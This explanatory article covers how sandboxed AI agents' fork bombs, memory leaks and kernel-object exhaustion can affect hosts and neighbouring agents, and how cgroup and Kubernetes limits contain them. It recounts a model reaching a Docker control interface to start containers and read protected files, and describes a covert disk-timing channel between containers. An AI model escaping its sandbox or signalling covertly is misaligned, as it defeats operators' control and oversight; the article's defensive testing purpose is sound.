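# Testing whether an AI agent's crash or resource exhaustion can affect its host or other agents

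## What separates an AI agent from its host and from other agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by issuing tool calls, such as shell commands, in a loop. Operators run those commands inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on a larger machine (the host), and one host often runs sandboxes for many agents. Resilience tests check what happens to everything else on the host when one agent endlessly starts processes, uses up the memory or crashes.

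The problem is older than AI agents. *Fork bomb stalls other Docker containers*, a post on the user forum of the container software Docker, describes an experiment by the operator of a shared notebook service. Each user had a container, a walled-off set of programs, and several containers shared one machine in a cluster under Kubernetes, a system that places and supervises containers across many machines. Inside one notebook, the operator's team ran a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The operator expected only that container to freeze, but other users' containers on the same machine stalled too. The usual remedy was to delete the container running the fork bomb, but the commands for stopping and deleting containers also stalled.

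This is one person's account, without measurements, and the service's users were people rather than agents. But an agent with a shell in a container is in the same position as that notebook user, and it can issue commands for hours without a break.

### The model, the harness and the sandbox

An agent usually runs in more than one place. The model runs on its provider's servers and produces text, including tool calls. The harness, a program on the operator's side, sends the conversation to the model. It also passes each tool call to the sandbox, the only part that executes what the model has written, and returns the output.

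*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way. Its harness is Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which manages the calls to the model provider and the agent's loop. The model has two tools, one for submitting an answer and one for shell commands, and Inspect routes the shell commands into a container.

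If the sandbox dies, its running processes end and anything they held in memory is lost. Deleting the sandbox also deletes its files, except those stored outside it. The harness can no longer run commands there and may spend some minutes waiting for output that never comes, but it still has the conversation record, so it can start a new sandbox and continue. The model itself is unaffected. It receives an error message instead of output, and its next tool call may well repeat the same command.

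So "the agent crashed" usually means that its sandbox crashed. But some developer tools run the harness in the same sandbox as the commands, so a sandbox crash also takes down the harness and its record. And if an operator runs the model on the host itself, exhausting the host's resources can take down the model too.

### Processes, kernels and containers

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides processor time and memory among processes. It also performs actions that processes cannot perform directly, such as opening a file, sending data over the network or starting another process. A process requests these actions through system calls.

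The kernel's resources are finite, including less obvious ones such as the number of processes that can exist at once. At Redbrick (2024), the student networking society at Dublin City University, a member "pen-tested" the login servers with a fork bomb and locked one of them up completely. Earlier administrators had set no limit on how many processes a user could run. The servers used ordinary user accounts, without containers. Accounts keep users out of each other's files, but without further limits they do little to control how much of the machine each user takes.

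A container is a group of processes with a restricted view and resource limits that shares the host's kernel. Four kernel mechanisms do most of the restricting on Linux:

- Namespaces restrict what the processes can see. A container gets its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own view of the file system, and a process inside it cannot stop a host process that it has no way to name.
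- Cgroups (control groups) restrict how much the processes can use. The kernel counts the group's memory, processor time and number of processes, and enforces a ceiling where the operator has set one.
- Capabilities restrict administrator powers. Linux splits the powers of the all-powerful root user into separate permissions, such as the right to reconfigure the network, so that root inside a container can hold only a few of them.
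- System-call filters restrict which requests the kernel will accept from the processes in the first place.

An operator can have one of these without the others. A container with well-made namespaces but no cgroup limits cannot see its neighbours, yet it can still starve them of resources, which fits what the forum poster observed. *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, adds that a container can still access whatever the operator passes into it. If a folder of access keys is visible inside the sandbox, filtering system calls does not make the keys secret.

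The same slides attribute the remaining risk to the shared kernel and recommend a virtual machine where that risk is too great. A virtual machine is a sandbox with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. If an agent crashes the kernel inside a virtual machine, the host's kernel keeps running. A userspace kernel falls between a container and a virtual machine. gVisor, the best-known example, is an ordinary program that handles most of the sandbox's system calls itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel.

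According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest hosting providers typically use small virtual machines or userspace kernels, while much of the open-source agent software and local developer tools use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. Standard containers therefore most need testing, at least outside the big providers.

Hypervisors are software and have flaws too. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026), a survey of 118 papers, describes an automated testing tool that found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities in two common virtualisation programs, QEMU and VirtualBox. It also calls the hypervisor a single point of failure, since one successful break-out can spread to every virtual machine on the host. Moving from containers to virtual machines replaces a large shared component with a smaller one, but the virtual machines still share the host's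 processor and disk.

### What a failure can reach

Outside the sandbox there are three places where a failure can do damage.

Tenable's *CIS Docker 1.13.0 L1 v1.0.0.audit*, an automated check against the Center for Internet Security's hardening rules for Docker, states that a fork bomb inside a container can crash the entire host, which then has to be restarted. The rule was written for an old version of Docker, and the claim is its rationale, not a measured result. The same mechanism still applies to any container that runs without a process limit.

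The second is neighbours, meaning other agents or workloads on the same host. They are often the first to be affected by a shortage, because they use the same memory and processor time.

The third is the management service, which starts, watches and stops sandboxes, along with the harness. Its failure deserves more attention than it gets, because it removes the means of repair. In the forum case, the neighbours stalled, and so did the delete command, which left the operator with no normal way to end the problem. A test that monitors only the neighbours would not detect the stalled delete command.

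A limit that protects agents from one another does not necessarily protect the host. The Kubernetes documentation page *Process ID Limits And Reservations* explains that limiting the number of processes in each pod (Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers) protects one pod from another, but does not guarantee that all the pods together will leave the machine unharmed. For example, fifty pods limited to 1,000 processes each can still try to start 50,000 in total. The limit also does not protect the node agents, the local programs through which Kubernetes manages the machine. Kubernetes therefore lets administrators reserve process IDs for the system's own use.

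### Contained failure, interference and escape

A test of one misbehaving agent can end in three ways.

In a contained failure, all the effects stay inside the sandbox where they began. The Jupyter forum post *JupyterLab singleuser kernels are disconnecting due to apparent auth and web socket* describes a notebook that kept losing its connection because it ran out of memory, although the symptoms looked like login and network faults. The user watched the available memory shrink while working through the notebook until the session crashed. Kubernetes then confirmed that the OOM killer, the kernel routine that kills processes when memory runs out, had ended the container. This was unpleasant for the user, but for everyone else the system was working as intended. Strictly, calling the failure contained would also require checking that neighbouring sandboxes were unaffected, and ordinary incident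 reports seldom include that.

Interference is a measurable effect on the host, a neighbour or the management service, without access to their data or control over them. 2i2c's *Incident report May 12 2025* (2025) describes an example in which no one attacked the service or read anyone else's files. 2i2c runs shared notebook services for researchers. During a short course with about 30 participants, servers took more than 15 minutes to start and running notebooks died. Instructors using the service for other purposes had the same trouble. The service guaranteed each user 8 GB of memory on a 32 GB machine and set no upper limit. At most four such guarantees fit on one machine, so users who went steadily above 8 GB took memory from the others.

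In that report, the first support ticket arrived at 20:15, and an engineer redeployed the central service, which seemed to help for a while. The engineers identified the missing memory limit at 14:30 the next day, more than eighteen hours after the ticket. They set explicit memory limits, and later made each user's guarantee equal to the limit. From the victim's side, interference looks like an unreliable service, and the victim's own logs may not show which neighbour is responsible.

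An escape is access to data or execution outside the sandbox that its configuration was meant to forbid. Reading a folder that the operator deliberately shared with the agent is therefore not an escape. Marchand and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model found that it could reach the evaluation host's Docker control interface over the network, and it used the interface to start containers and read protected files. The boundary between the sandbox and the management service failed because the sandbox could reach the control interface. A defender can check for this by confirming, from inside the sandbox, that no such interface is reachable. The fix is to remove the interface and, where an agent needs some function of it, to offer a narrow substitute that performs only fixed operations.

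Resource exhaustion usually threatens availability by stopping or slowing work without exposing secrets, whereas escape threatens secrecy and control. Baviskar and colleagues note that most defences against virtual machine escapes put confidentiality and integrity first, and that few protect availability. Escape benchmarks also leave out availability by design. Marchand and colleagues count a run as a success only if the model retrieves a particular string from a file on the host, so a model that froze the whole machine without reading the file would score zero. This is a sensible way to measure escape, but a good result on such a benchmark doesn't show whether a sandbox can contain a fork bomb.

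In a plain container, the same kernel enforces the memory limit and keeps processes away from the host's files. Without a memory limit, a container can use up memory that the others need, and a flaw in the kernel's code can let a process escape and reach the host's files. A failed attempt to exploit such a flaw can also crash the kernel, which takes down every container on the host. It therefore makes sense to test for exhaustion and escape in one programme, even though each needs its own measurements.

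### Accidents and attacks

Many recorded cases of resource exhaustion began as mistakes. When Kubernetes (2019) announced limits on the number of processes, it explained that runaway processes occasionally appear, particularly in test clusters. A University of Washington course page advises students to run their assignment under a lower process limit and keep a second session open for clean-up, because a program that copies itself in an endless loop can take all of a student's process slots and leave the student unable to stop it. A build tool with no cap on parallel jobs may also start hundreds of compilers by accident.

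Some people exhaust resources on purpose, with or without malice. The operator in *How to deal with the "fork bomb"?* put containers with shell access online as an April Fools' joke. The service ran well for a long time, until a user discovered that a fork bomb worked there.

With AI agents, accidental and deliberate resource exhaustion are hard to tell apart, even afterwards. An agent might start a thousand processes because its script has a bug, because a web page it read contained hostile instructions, or because the load served some goal of its own. The kernel receives the same system calls in each case, so the agent's intent doesn't affect whether the sandbox's limits hold against them. Intent does matter for estimating how often something will happen, and a deliberate attacker will look for the weakest limit and try again after a failure. A test result that depends on the agent meaning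 well would no longer be valid once the agent followed hostile instructions from a web page.

However, tests should include mild overuse as well as extreme cases, since the extreme cases don't necessarily cover it. At 2i2c, several people used somewhat more memory than their guarantee at the same time. *One rogue container kills the whole host OS (macOS)* describes a Mac on which a download program running too many parallel downloads made the other containers, the Docker engine and finally the computer itself stop responding. This happened even though Docker runs its containers inside a virtual machine on a Mac, and the owner had allotted Docker only 4 of 10 processor cores and 6 of 16 GB of memory. One possible explanation is that capping processors and memory doesn't limit disk and network traffic, and a download program uses both heavily.

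## How do resource limits contain a fork bomb or runaway memory use?

On Linux, most of the relevant limits are cgroup settings. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the current version, describes cgroups as a tree. Every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, a new process starts in its parent's cgroup, and a limit on one cgroup covers everything below it in the tree. A program therefore can't escape its container's limits by starting copies of itself, provided that processes in the container can't change those limits or move themselves elsewhere in the tree. A defender can check this by trying both from inside the container and confirming that the kernel refuses.

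The kernel's default for each of these limits is "max", which means no limit at all.

### A fork bomb under a process limit

In the simplest fork bomb, every copy starts one more copy each round, so the number of copies doubles each time and reaches 32,768 after fifteen rounds. According to the Kubernetes documentation, some Linux installations allow only that many process IDs for the entire machine. If each round took ten milliseconds, a fork bomb with no limit would use them all in 150 milliseconds. Real growth slows as the copies compete for the processors, but an operator still has little chance of intervening before the process IDs run out.

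Now suppose the container has a limit of 1,000 processes, set by pids.max, and is running 10 before the fork bomb starts. After nine rounds the fork bomb has 512 copies, so the container has 522 processes. In the tenth round all 512 copies try to start another. The first 478 attempts succeed and the other 34 fail with EAGAIN, the error code for "try again", but the kernel doesn't kill any processes.

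Once a cgroup reaches its process limit, its existing processes can still compute, use more memory, write files and send data over the network, but they can't start new processes. The harness usually can't start the shell it needs for the agent's next command either. An administrator outside the cgroup can still move an existing process into it, because the limit applies only to creating processes, but that process can't start another one once inside.

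The sandbox doesn't recover by itself. The copies keep trying to create more, and whenever one process exits, another takes its place, so killing them one at a time rarely works. Heo describes a setting, cgroup.kill, that kills every process in a cgroup and its descendants, including any being created at that moment. The kernel also records the highest number of processes so far in pids.peak and how often the cgroup hit its limit in pids.events.

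pids.max counts threads (the separate strands of execution within a process) as well as processes. A program with 200 threads uses 200 of the 1,000 allowed, so a limit that looks generous for processes can leave little room for a parallel build.

### Where the process limit comes from

Docker's *Resource constraints* states that containers have no resource limits by default. The Center for Internet Security's rule on process limits, as reproduced by Powerpipe, a tool that checks systems against security benchmarks, gives Docker's default as 0, meaning no restriction, and uses 100 in its example. The option restricts how many processes exist at once, although the rule's wording suggests that it restricts forks within a period of time. A program that starts and ends short-lived processes all day may therefore never reach the limit. Podman, a container tool with much the same commands as Docker,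 sets a default limit of 2,048 processes, so whether a fork bomb is contained can depend on which tool runs the container image.

In Kubernetes, all the containers in a pod share one limit on process IDs. An administrator sets it for each machine, as PodPidsLimit in the configuration of the kubelet, a Kubernetes node agent. According to *KEP-757*, the Kubernetes design proposal for this limit, a value of -1 lets a pod use every process ID that the machine makes available to pods. Some distributions set a lower limit. For its OpenShift service on Amazon's cloud, Red Hat lists a default of 4,096 per pod, up from 1,024 in versions before 4.11.

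Because the limit is set on each machine, it may differ for the same pod depending on where Kubernetes places it. A defender should read pids.max on the host running the sandbox rather than infer it from the pod's specification.

It also means that an administrator who wants a low process ID limit for agents must impose it on every other pod on the machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-6063* proposes a separate limit for each pod and names AI agent sandboxes among the reasons. The lower of the pod's and the machine's limits would apply, so a pod's limit could be stricter than the machine's but not looser. The proposal allows values from 128 to 16,384. The minimum is based on a measurement of pods with several containers, which never used more than 47 process IDs. A first experimental version is planned for Kubernetes 1.38.

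Kubernetes' kubelet can also evict (terminate) pods when a machine runs short of process IDs. But it checks only at intervals, and a fast enough rise in process ID use can make the machine unstable between checks, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Eviction therefore helps with slow process leaks, but containing a fork bomb requires a hard limit on process IDs.

### A memory leak under a memory limit

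The kernel can take some memory back from a running program, but it can't take back process IDs, so a memory leak goes through more stages. For example, suppose a container has memory.high set to 3 GiB and memory.max set to 4 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and a bug in an agent's test script makes it keep allocating memory.

The kernel doesn't restrict the container's memory use below 3 GiB, provided the host has memory to spare. When usage passes that threshold, set by memory.high, the kernel slows the container's processes and tries hard to reclaim memory. The page cache is the easiest to reclaim because it holds copies of file contents that the kernel can read from disk again. The script's own data exists nowhere else, so the kernel can free that memory only by writing the data to swap, an area of disk reserved for this.

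Exceeding memory.high never triggers the OOM killer, and usage can rise past the limit in extreme conditions. Heo recommends memory.high where an external program watches the container and either grants more memory or ends the work. Without such a program, the script may run very slowly for a long time. From the harness's side this looks like a hung command, and the log may show a timeout but nothing about memory.

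When a container's memory use reaches memory.max and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, the kernel runs the OOM killer inside the container's cgroup. The OOM killer won't kill any process outside that cgroup, so the failure stays contained. By default it kills a single process, usually one that uses a lot of memory. If it kills the test script, the agent sees a failed command and can try something else, but if it kills the container's main process, the whole sandbox ends.

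If memory.oom.group is set, the kernel instead kills all the processes in the cgroup together. This suits programs whose processes depend on each other, such as a server and its database. But if an agent's harness runs in the same cgroup as its tools, a compiler that uses too much memory would get the harness killed too, and the conversation record would be lost. Processes with an oom_score_adj of -1000 are exempt from both individual and group kills, so a defender should check that no process in the sandbox has this value. Otherwise, the process holding the memory may survive.

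Swap needs its own limit. In cgroup v2, memory.max doesn't include swap, and memory.swap.max is unlimited by default. A leaking container on a host with 16 GiB of swap could fill its 4 GiB of memory and then all of the swap, slowing the disk for everyone. Setting memory.swap.max to zero makes the OOM killer act sooner and the outcome easier to predict. Not every kernel supports swap limits, and Docker's documentation shows the warning that `docker info` prints when they are unavailable.

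Many containers keep temporary files in a file system that exists only in memory, and the kernel counts those files toward the container's memory use. Killing a process doesn't delete the files it wrote there, so an agent that fills that file system can reach memory.max again immediately after a kill.

### Processor time, disk and open files

For processor time, cpu.max limits how much a cgroup may use in each period, which is a tenth of a second by default. When several cgroups compete for the processors, cpu.weight divides the time among them in proportion to their weights. The time is divided between cgroups before it is divided between processes, so a container with 1,000 busy copies of a fork bomb is entitled to no more than a neighbour of equal weight with one busy process. Both settings slow the work down without producing an error.

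Cgroups limit disk use less completely. The io.max setting limits how many bytes and operations per second a cgroup may send to a disk, but not how much data the disk ends up holding, so an agent that writes slowly can still fill it. An agent can also create millions of tiny files and use up the inodes, the records a file system keeps for each file, while plenty of space remains. Containing either problem requires a file system limit, such as a quota, or a separate fixed-size volume for each sandbox.

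| Resource | Cgroup v2 limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and threads | pids.max | New ones fail; existing ones continue |
| Memory | memory.high, then memory.max | Slowdown, then the OOM killer |
| Swap | memory.swap.max | The kernel stops swapping out the container's data |
| Processor time | cpu.max | Slowdown |
| Disk traffic | io.max | Reads and writes wait |
| Disk space | None | Needs a quota or a fixed-size volume |
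| Inodes | None | Needs a quota or a fixed-size volume |
| Open files | None | Needs a limit per process |

Ulimits, an older mechanism, cap the number of files each process can have open. Kubernetes' *KEP-5758*, a proposal to let users set ulimits for a container, warns that many containers with high limits can exhaust the kernel's table of open files, and that programs across the machine, including system services, may then fail to open files. Because the limit applies to each process separately, a container allowed 1,000 processes with a limit of 1,024 open files each can have about a million files open.

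The nproc ulimit also caps the number of processes, but it is a poor substitute for pids.max because the kernel counts processes per user ID across the whole host. In the proposal's example, ten containers run under the same user ID with an nproc of 1,000, so they all share that limit. A fork bomb in one container would use up the shared limit and stop the other nine from starting new processes. A defender can check for this problem by looking up which host user ID each sandbox runs under. The fix is to use pids.max, with different user IDs where possible.

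### Which limit fires first

Several of these limits usually apply at once, and what fails depends on which one the agent reaches first. Reaching a limit on a single process produces an error that the program may be able to handle. Reaching the container's limit gets a process inside the sandbox killed. If neither limit stops the growth, the host runs short of memory, and the kernel selects a process to kill from the entire machine.

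The code-sandbox service, for example, runs submitted code in a Kubernetes pod. Each piece of code ran as a subprocess with an address-space limit of 512 MB, but the whole pod could use only 256 MiB. Code that actually used its allotted memory would hit the pod's limit first, and the OOM killer might then kill the service itself. In May 2026, eformat (2026), a developer on the project, raised the pod's limit to 704 MiB, left the subprocess limit unchanged, and tried a 600 MB allocation. This time the subprocess reached its own limit first and got an ordinary memory error, the parent service returned a normal response, and the pod did not restart.

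One allocation by one process is a weak test, though, because a per-process limit doesn't cap the total memory used by several processes. Two subprocesses using 400 MB each would both stay under the 512 MB limit but together exceed the pod's 704 MiB limit, so the pod's limit still matters as a backup. Google's *3. Adjust Limits*, a documentation page for the Sandbox2 library, describes the same kind of address-space limit, with 4 GiB in its example. Such limits can also stop harmless programs, because some language runtimes reserve far more address space than they use.

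It also matters which resource limit is reached first. Heo explains that processes have their own limit because a fork bomb is likely to run out of process slots before it reaches a memory limit, but that depends on the limits chosen. If each copy needs 1 MiB, a container with 4 GiB of memory holds about 4,000 copies. With pids.max at 1,000, the fork bomb stops growing at roughly 1 GiB, without a kill. With pids.max at 10,000, it reaches memory.max first. The OOM killer then removes one copy, the others immediately replace it, and this can go on until something ends the whole group.

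### When the limits add up to more than the host has

Each limit described so far applies to one container. The kernel doesn't check whether the containers' combined limits exceed the machine's resources, and Heo says that they may.

For example, if an operator reserves 4 GiB of a 64 GiB host's memory for the system, the remaining 60 GiB can cover 15 agents with limits of 4 GiB each. If the operator runs 20 such agents, their limits total 80 GiB. They exhaust the 60 GiB when they average 3 GiB each, so memory can run out before any agent reaches its limit. If they keep growing, the kernel runs the OOM killer for the whole host, which may kill a process belonging to the management service or to an agent that was using barely more memory than usual.

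The counters in `memory.events` help show afterwards where a memory shortage began. `oom` counts the times a cgroup reached its own limit and couldn't get more memory. `oom_kill` counts processes in the cgroup killed by any OOM killer, including the host's. If `oom_kill` has risen but `oom` hasn't, the shortage began further up the cgroup tree.

An operator can protect the host by placing all the agents under one parent cgroup with a memory.max of 60 GiB, so that the OOM killer kills only agent processes. One agent's memory use can still get another agent killed. To prevent this, the operator has to run at most 15 agents or lower each agent's limit to 3 GiB. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses 3 GiB by default for both the guaranteed memory and the limit of each sandbox, so 20 of its sandboxes would fit exactly within the 60 GiB.

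Process IDs work the same way. Suppose the host's total, pid_max, is 32,768 and the operator keeps 2,768 for the system. That leaves 30,000, or 1,500 for each of 20 agents. With Podman's default limit of 2,048 per container, sixteen containers at their limit would use all 32,768, and the limits of twenty would add up to 40,960. The Kubernetes documentation gives a larger example, in which pid_max is 262,144 and fewer than 250 pods are limited to 1,000 each, leaving at least 12,144. The operator has to do this calculation, because Kubernetes takes memory and processor time into account when it places a pod, but not process IDs.

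Running out of process IDs is in one way worse than running out of memory, because the kernel has no equivalent of the OOM killer to free them. Nobody can start a new process, including an administrator trying to log in. This is one plausible reason the stop and delete commands hung in the notebook case described earlier.

### Why the limits can't simply be very low

Tiny limits would avoid all this arithmetic, but agents need the memory. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software-repair tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark and sampled memory and processor use once a second. Each task ran in its own Podman container without resource limits. Of the 144 runs, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on a local graphics processor, and 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks.

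The agent program itself used about 185 MB of memory, and this barely changed. Nearly all other memory use came from the commands it ran. Test suites and package installations typically raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB before it fell back. Peaks ranged from 197 MB on the lightest task to about 4 GB on the heaviest, and bursts lasted only one or two seconds. Processor use averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so memory limits how many agents fit on a machine.

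The most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The paper uses that ratio as its headline figure, though it comes from a single, atypical task. A memory limit set at the peak would leave over 90% of the memory idle most of the time, while one near the average would kill the agent's first demanding test run. The OpenHands default of 3 GiB would also have been too low for this task.

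An operator also cannot determine the right memory limit from the early part of a run, because a limit that is high enough for the first attempt at a command may be too low by the fifth. Most runs contained stretches in which the agent repeated the same test command at least three times, and as many as 56. Memory sometimes built up between attempts, by as much as 502 MB.

Zheng and colleagues argue that killing an agent is also unusually damaging because it destroys the conversation held in memory. This is true for set-ups like theirs, where the harness runs inside the container.

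Limits that are too low also distort what an evaluation measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each have a recommended amount of memory and processor, under six resource configurations with the same model, harness and tasks. In the strictest configuration, Kubernetes guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed any container that exceeded it. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks in that configuration, 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% without a cap.

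Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommendation did not change success rates beyond statistical noise, apparently because most of the agents that crashed would not have solved the task anyway. Above that level, success rates rose faster than errors fell, and uncapped runs scored 6 percentage points higher than those with the strictest limits. Looser limits let agents install large libraries or run heavy test suites that tight limits rule out. The effect depends heavily on the tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems.

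Anthropic recommends that evaluators set a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee worked well. Terminal-Bench later adopted the method for version 4.0, choosing the settings by running its tasks with ample resources, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

This advice conflicts with the lesson of the 2i2c incident, where the engineers set the memory guarantee equal to the limit so that users could not take memory from each other. If each task's sandbox has a guarantee of 2 GiB and a limit of 6 GiB, the 60 GiB in the earlier example can hold 30 sandboxes based on their guarantees, but only 10 based on their limits.

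How many agents a host can safely run depends on whether their memory use peaks at the same time. Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest that a heavy task needs its peak memory less than 2% of the time. If 20 agents with 4 GiB limits each peaked 2% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of 15 peaking at once would be far below one in a trillion. But the peaks may not be independent, because an evaluation often starts many agents at once on similar tasks, and memory in these measurements tended to peak about two thirds of the way through a run. Agents that all read the same hostile instructions would not be independent at all. An operator can reasonably overcommit memory for ordinary work by trusted users, but for agents that run untrusted code, it is safer to keep the sum of the limits within the host's memory, even though fewer agents will fit.

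When sandboxes hit their memory limit, NVIDIA's *Debugging OpenSandbox Sandboxes* suggests counting the memory kills across a whole batch of runs to help tell a runaway agent from a limit set too low. These kills often show up as exit code 137, which means the kernel killed the process by force. Kills that cluster on a few tasks point to runaway code in those tasks, while kills spread evenly across the batch suggest that the limit is too low.

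Zheng and colleagues propose limiting each command separately rather than raising limits. Their prototype runs each shell command in its own temporary cgroup, nested under the agent's, so that a test run using too many resources can be slowed or stopped without affecting the agent program. The agent may announce beforehand that a command will need a lot of memory, and if the command runs out of memory, the agent receives a message suggesting a smaller attempt. The announcements are only advisory, which is safer than relying on them because an agent following hostile instructions could announce anything.

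There is little evidence for the prototype so far. The main trial replayed three recorded memory traces at 50 times their original speed. Together they needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. The OOM killer ended one of the three when the prototype was not used, but all three finished with it because the kernel delayed the two low-priority ones. The trial involved no live agents, and the prototype depends on kernel changes that were still under review at the time.

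## How can an agent that stays within its limits, or crashes, still affect others?

Resource limits apply only to what the kernel charges to a container's cgroup. An agent can also cause work in the kernel's own threads or in a service on the host, which the kernel doesn't charge to the agent's container. It can cause a lot of this unaccounted work while every counter in its own cgroup stays below the limit.

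In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) found that on one of their machines, a container using about 5% of one processor core caused enough work elsewhere to keep more than ten cores busy.

### Work outside the container's cgroup

A process inherits its cgroup from the process that started it, even when it does work for another. Kernel threads are not started by containers and belong to the root cgroup, where no container's limit applies. If a process in a container makes a request that the kernel completes in one of these threads, the container's limit doesn't cover that work.

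Gao and colleagues describe four ways in which work ends up outside the container that caused it:

- The kernel starts an ordinary program on the host in response to an event in the container. The program's parent is a kernel thread, so the program runs in the root cgroup too.
- An existing kernel thread does the work, for example by writing data to disk.
- A service on the host reacts to something in the container, as the system log does when it records an event.
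- The processor interrupts whatever is running to deal with a device such as a network card. The kernel charges this time to no cgroup, and the interrupted process, which may belong to a neighbour, has to wait.

None of these requires a kernel bug or root privileges on the host. The researchers tried them in Docker containers with limits on processor time, memory and disk traffic. One test machine was a desktop with 12 logical cores, a hard disk and Linux 4.20. The other was a dedicated Amazon server with 36 cores, solid-state storage and Linux 4.15. They ran five case studies:

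| Activity in the container | Where the extra work ran | Largest effect reported | Reading on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs crashed | Crash reporter | About 200 times the container's own processor use | Number of crash-reporter processes |
| Requests to write pending data to disk | Kernel threads | A neighbour's sequential writes fell to 2% of normal | Time spent waiting for the disk |
| Events that the host logs | Logging and audit services | About 20% processor use and 2 MB/s of disk writes | Processor time and disk writes of those services |
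| Terminal output | Docker's own processes and kernel threads | About three times the container's one-core limit in total | Processor time of Docker's cgroup |
| Network traffic | Interrupt handling | About 40% overhead with 10,000 firewall rules, mostly on one core | Interrupt time per core |

In the first case, each crash in the container made the kernel start Apport, Ubuntu's crash reporter, on the host. Reporting a crash took far more processor time than the crash did. The kernel also spread the Apport processes over all the host's cores, although the container was confined to one. On the desktop, all 12 cores were fully used when the container was using 7.4% of one core. A limit of 50 processes lowered the ratio of host work to container work, but it was still 98 to 1 on the desktop and 144 to 1 on the Amazon server. Host memory use rose by about 1 GB, while Docker's statistics showed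 under 16 MB for the container.

A neighbour's processor benchmark lost about 95% of its score on the desktop and 84% on the Amazon server. Putting the two containers on different cores barely helped, because the neighbour was competing with Apport, not with the crashing container. These are worst cases, from a program that did nothing but crash. An agent whose tests crash occasionally would slow its neighbours much less.

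In the disk case, Linux normally holds a program's writes in memory and copies them to disk later, but a program can ask the kernel to copy all pending data at once, including data from other containers. Docker's statistics showed no disk traffic for the container making these requests. The researchers used the resulting delays to pass data between two containers at 2 bits per second, with a 2% error rate. Two agents can therefore communicate slowly through interference, which network rules don't cover.

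On the desktop's slower disk, log entries queued up faster than the host could write them, so the log service kept writing long after the container had gone idle. A test would miss this later activity if it stopped measuring when the agent stopped.

A defender can detect unaccounted work by subtracting the processor time of all the containers' cgroups from the host's total and comparing the remainder with its value on an idle host. If a 12-core host has 10.6 cores busy and the containers account for 0.1, kernel threads, host services or interrupts are using the other 10.5. In cgroup v2, a neighbouring container's `cpu.pressure` and `io.pressure` files show how long its processes waited for the processor or for I/O.

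*SchedBlame* (2026) describes a tool that attributes a container's wait for a processor to the cgroup responsible. The tool supports kernels 4.18 and 5.10, and its developers have tested it only with cgroup v1. It doesn't cover competition for processor caches or memory bandwidth. If a crash reporter caused the wait, such a tool would presumably attribute it to the reporter's cgroup, not to the container whose program crashed.

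Cgroup v2 partly closes this gap by letting the kernel track which container wrote each piece of pending data and count the disk traffic toward that container. According to Heo's kernel documentation, the file system must support this, and ext4, XFS and Btrfs do. On other file systems, the traffic still counts toward the root cgroup.

Gao and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem of forced disk writes. If a container requests the writes but has written no data itself, the kernel counts them against the neighbouring containers whose data goes to disk. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting how often a container can make such requests. They say that to account for work in shared kernel threads, the kernel would have to measure each job and attribute it to the process that caused it, which would take a lot of development and slow the system down.

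### Kernel objects that containers share

Containers also share objects that exist only inside the kernel, such as counters, tables and records. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Demons in the Shared Kernel*, found that one container can use up some of these objects and leave other containers unable to work, even when they have plenty of memory and processor time. Of the 13 kinds of control they list for cgroup v1, only the process limit covers such an object.

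The researchers' main example is the counter of open files. Linux treats many things as files, so opening a document, starting a program, making a network connection and setting certain timers all add to this counter. The whole host shares one counter, with one maximum. In their test, a container running as an ordinary user, with no administrator capabilities and with a system-call filter, reached the maximum within seconds. After that, neither the neighbouring container nor the host could open files.

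The paper reports that even root on the host was affected, although the kernel code it prints exempts processes with administrator powers. An operator shouldn't count on that exemption for recovery.

To find out how common such objects are, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that analyses the kernel's source code and ran it on Linux 5.10. It found 1,844 shared objects that a container could reach. They excluded 342 that already had a limit per user or per namespace, and another 492 that they found on inspection could not be exhausted. Their test programs could repeatedly consume 501 of the remaining 1,010.

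This doesn't amount to 501 working attacks. Consuming an object repeatedly doesn't prove that a container can use it up, or that anyone would notice. The researchers carried only seven through to a full test, choosing objects whose exhaustion they knew would matter. They ran those tests on a local machine with Linux 5.3.1 and on servers rented from four cloud providers:

| Shared object | Effect once it runs out | Clouds affected | Reading on the host |
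|---|---|---|---|
| Process IDs | New processes fail | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Number of threads against `pid_max` |
| Allowance for pending writes | File writes slow down by over 90% | Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba | `Dirty` in `/proc/meminfo` |
| Inodes | No new files | Alibaba | Free inodes on each file system |
| Open files | Opening files and starting programs fail | All four | `file-nr` against `file-max` |
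| Terminals | New SSH logins fail | All four | `pty/nr` against `pty/max` |
| Tracked network connections | Packets get lost at random | All four | `nf_conntrack_count` against `nf_conntrack_max` |
| Random numbers | Reads have to wait | Microsoft, Alibaba | Time taken by a read |

The researchers set up the containers themselves, on servers nobody else was using. The results apply to an operator who runs many agents' containers on one rented server. They don't show that one cloud customer could disturb another, because cloud providers usually put different customers in different virtual machines.

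The table includes process IDs even though cgroups can limit them. Yang and colleagues explain that the process limit stops ordinary forking but doesn't count kernel threads that start on a container's behalf, even though those threads also use process IDs.

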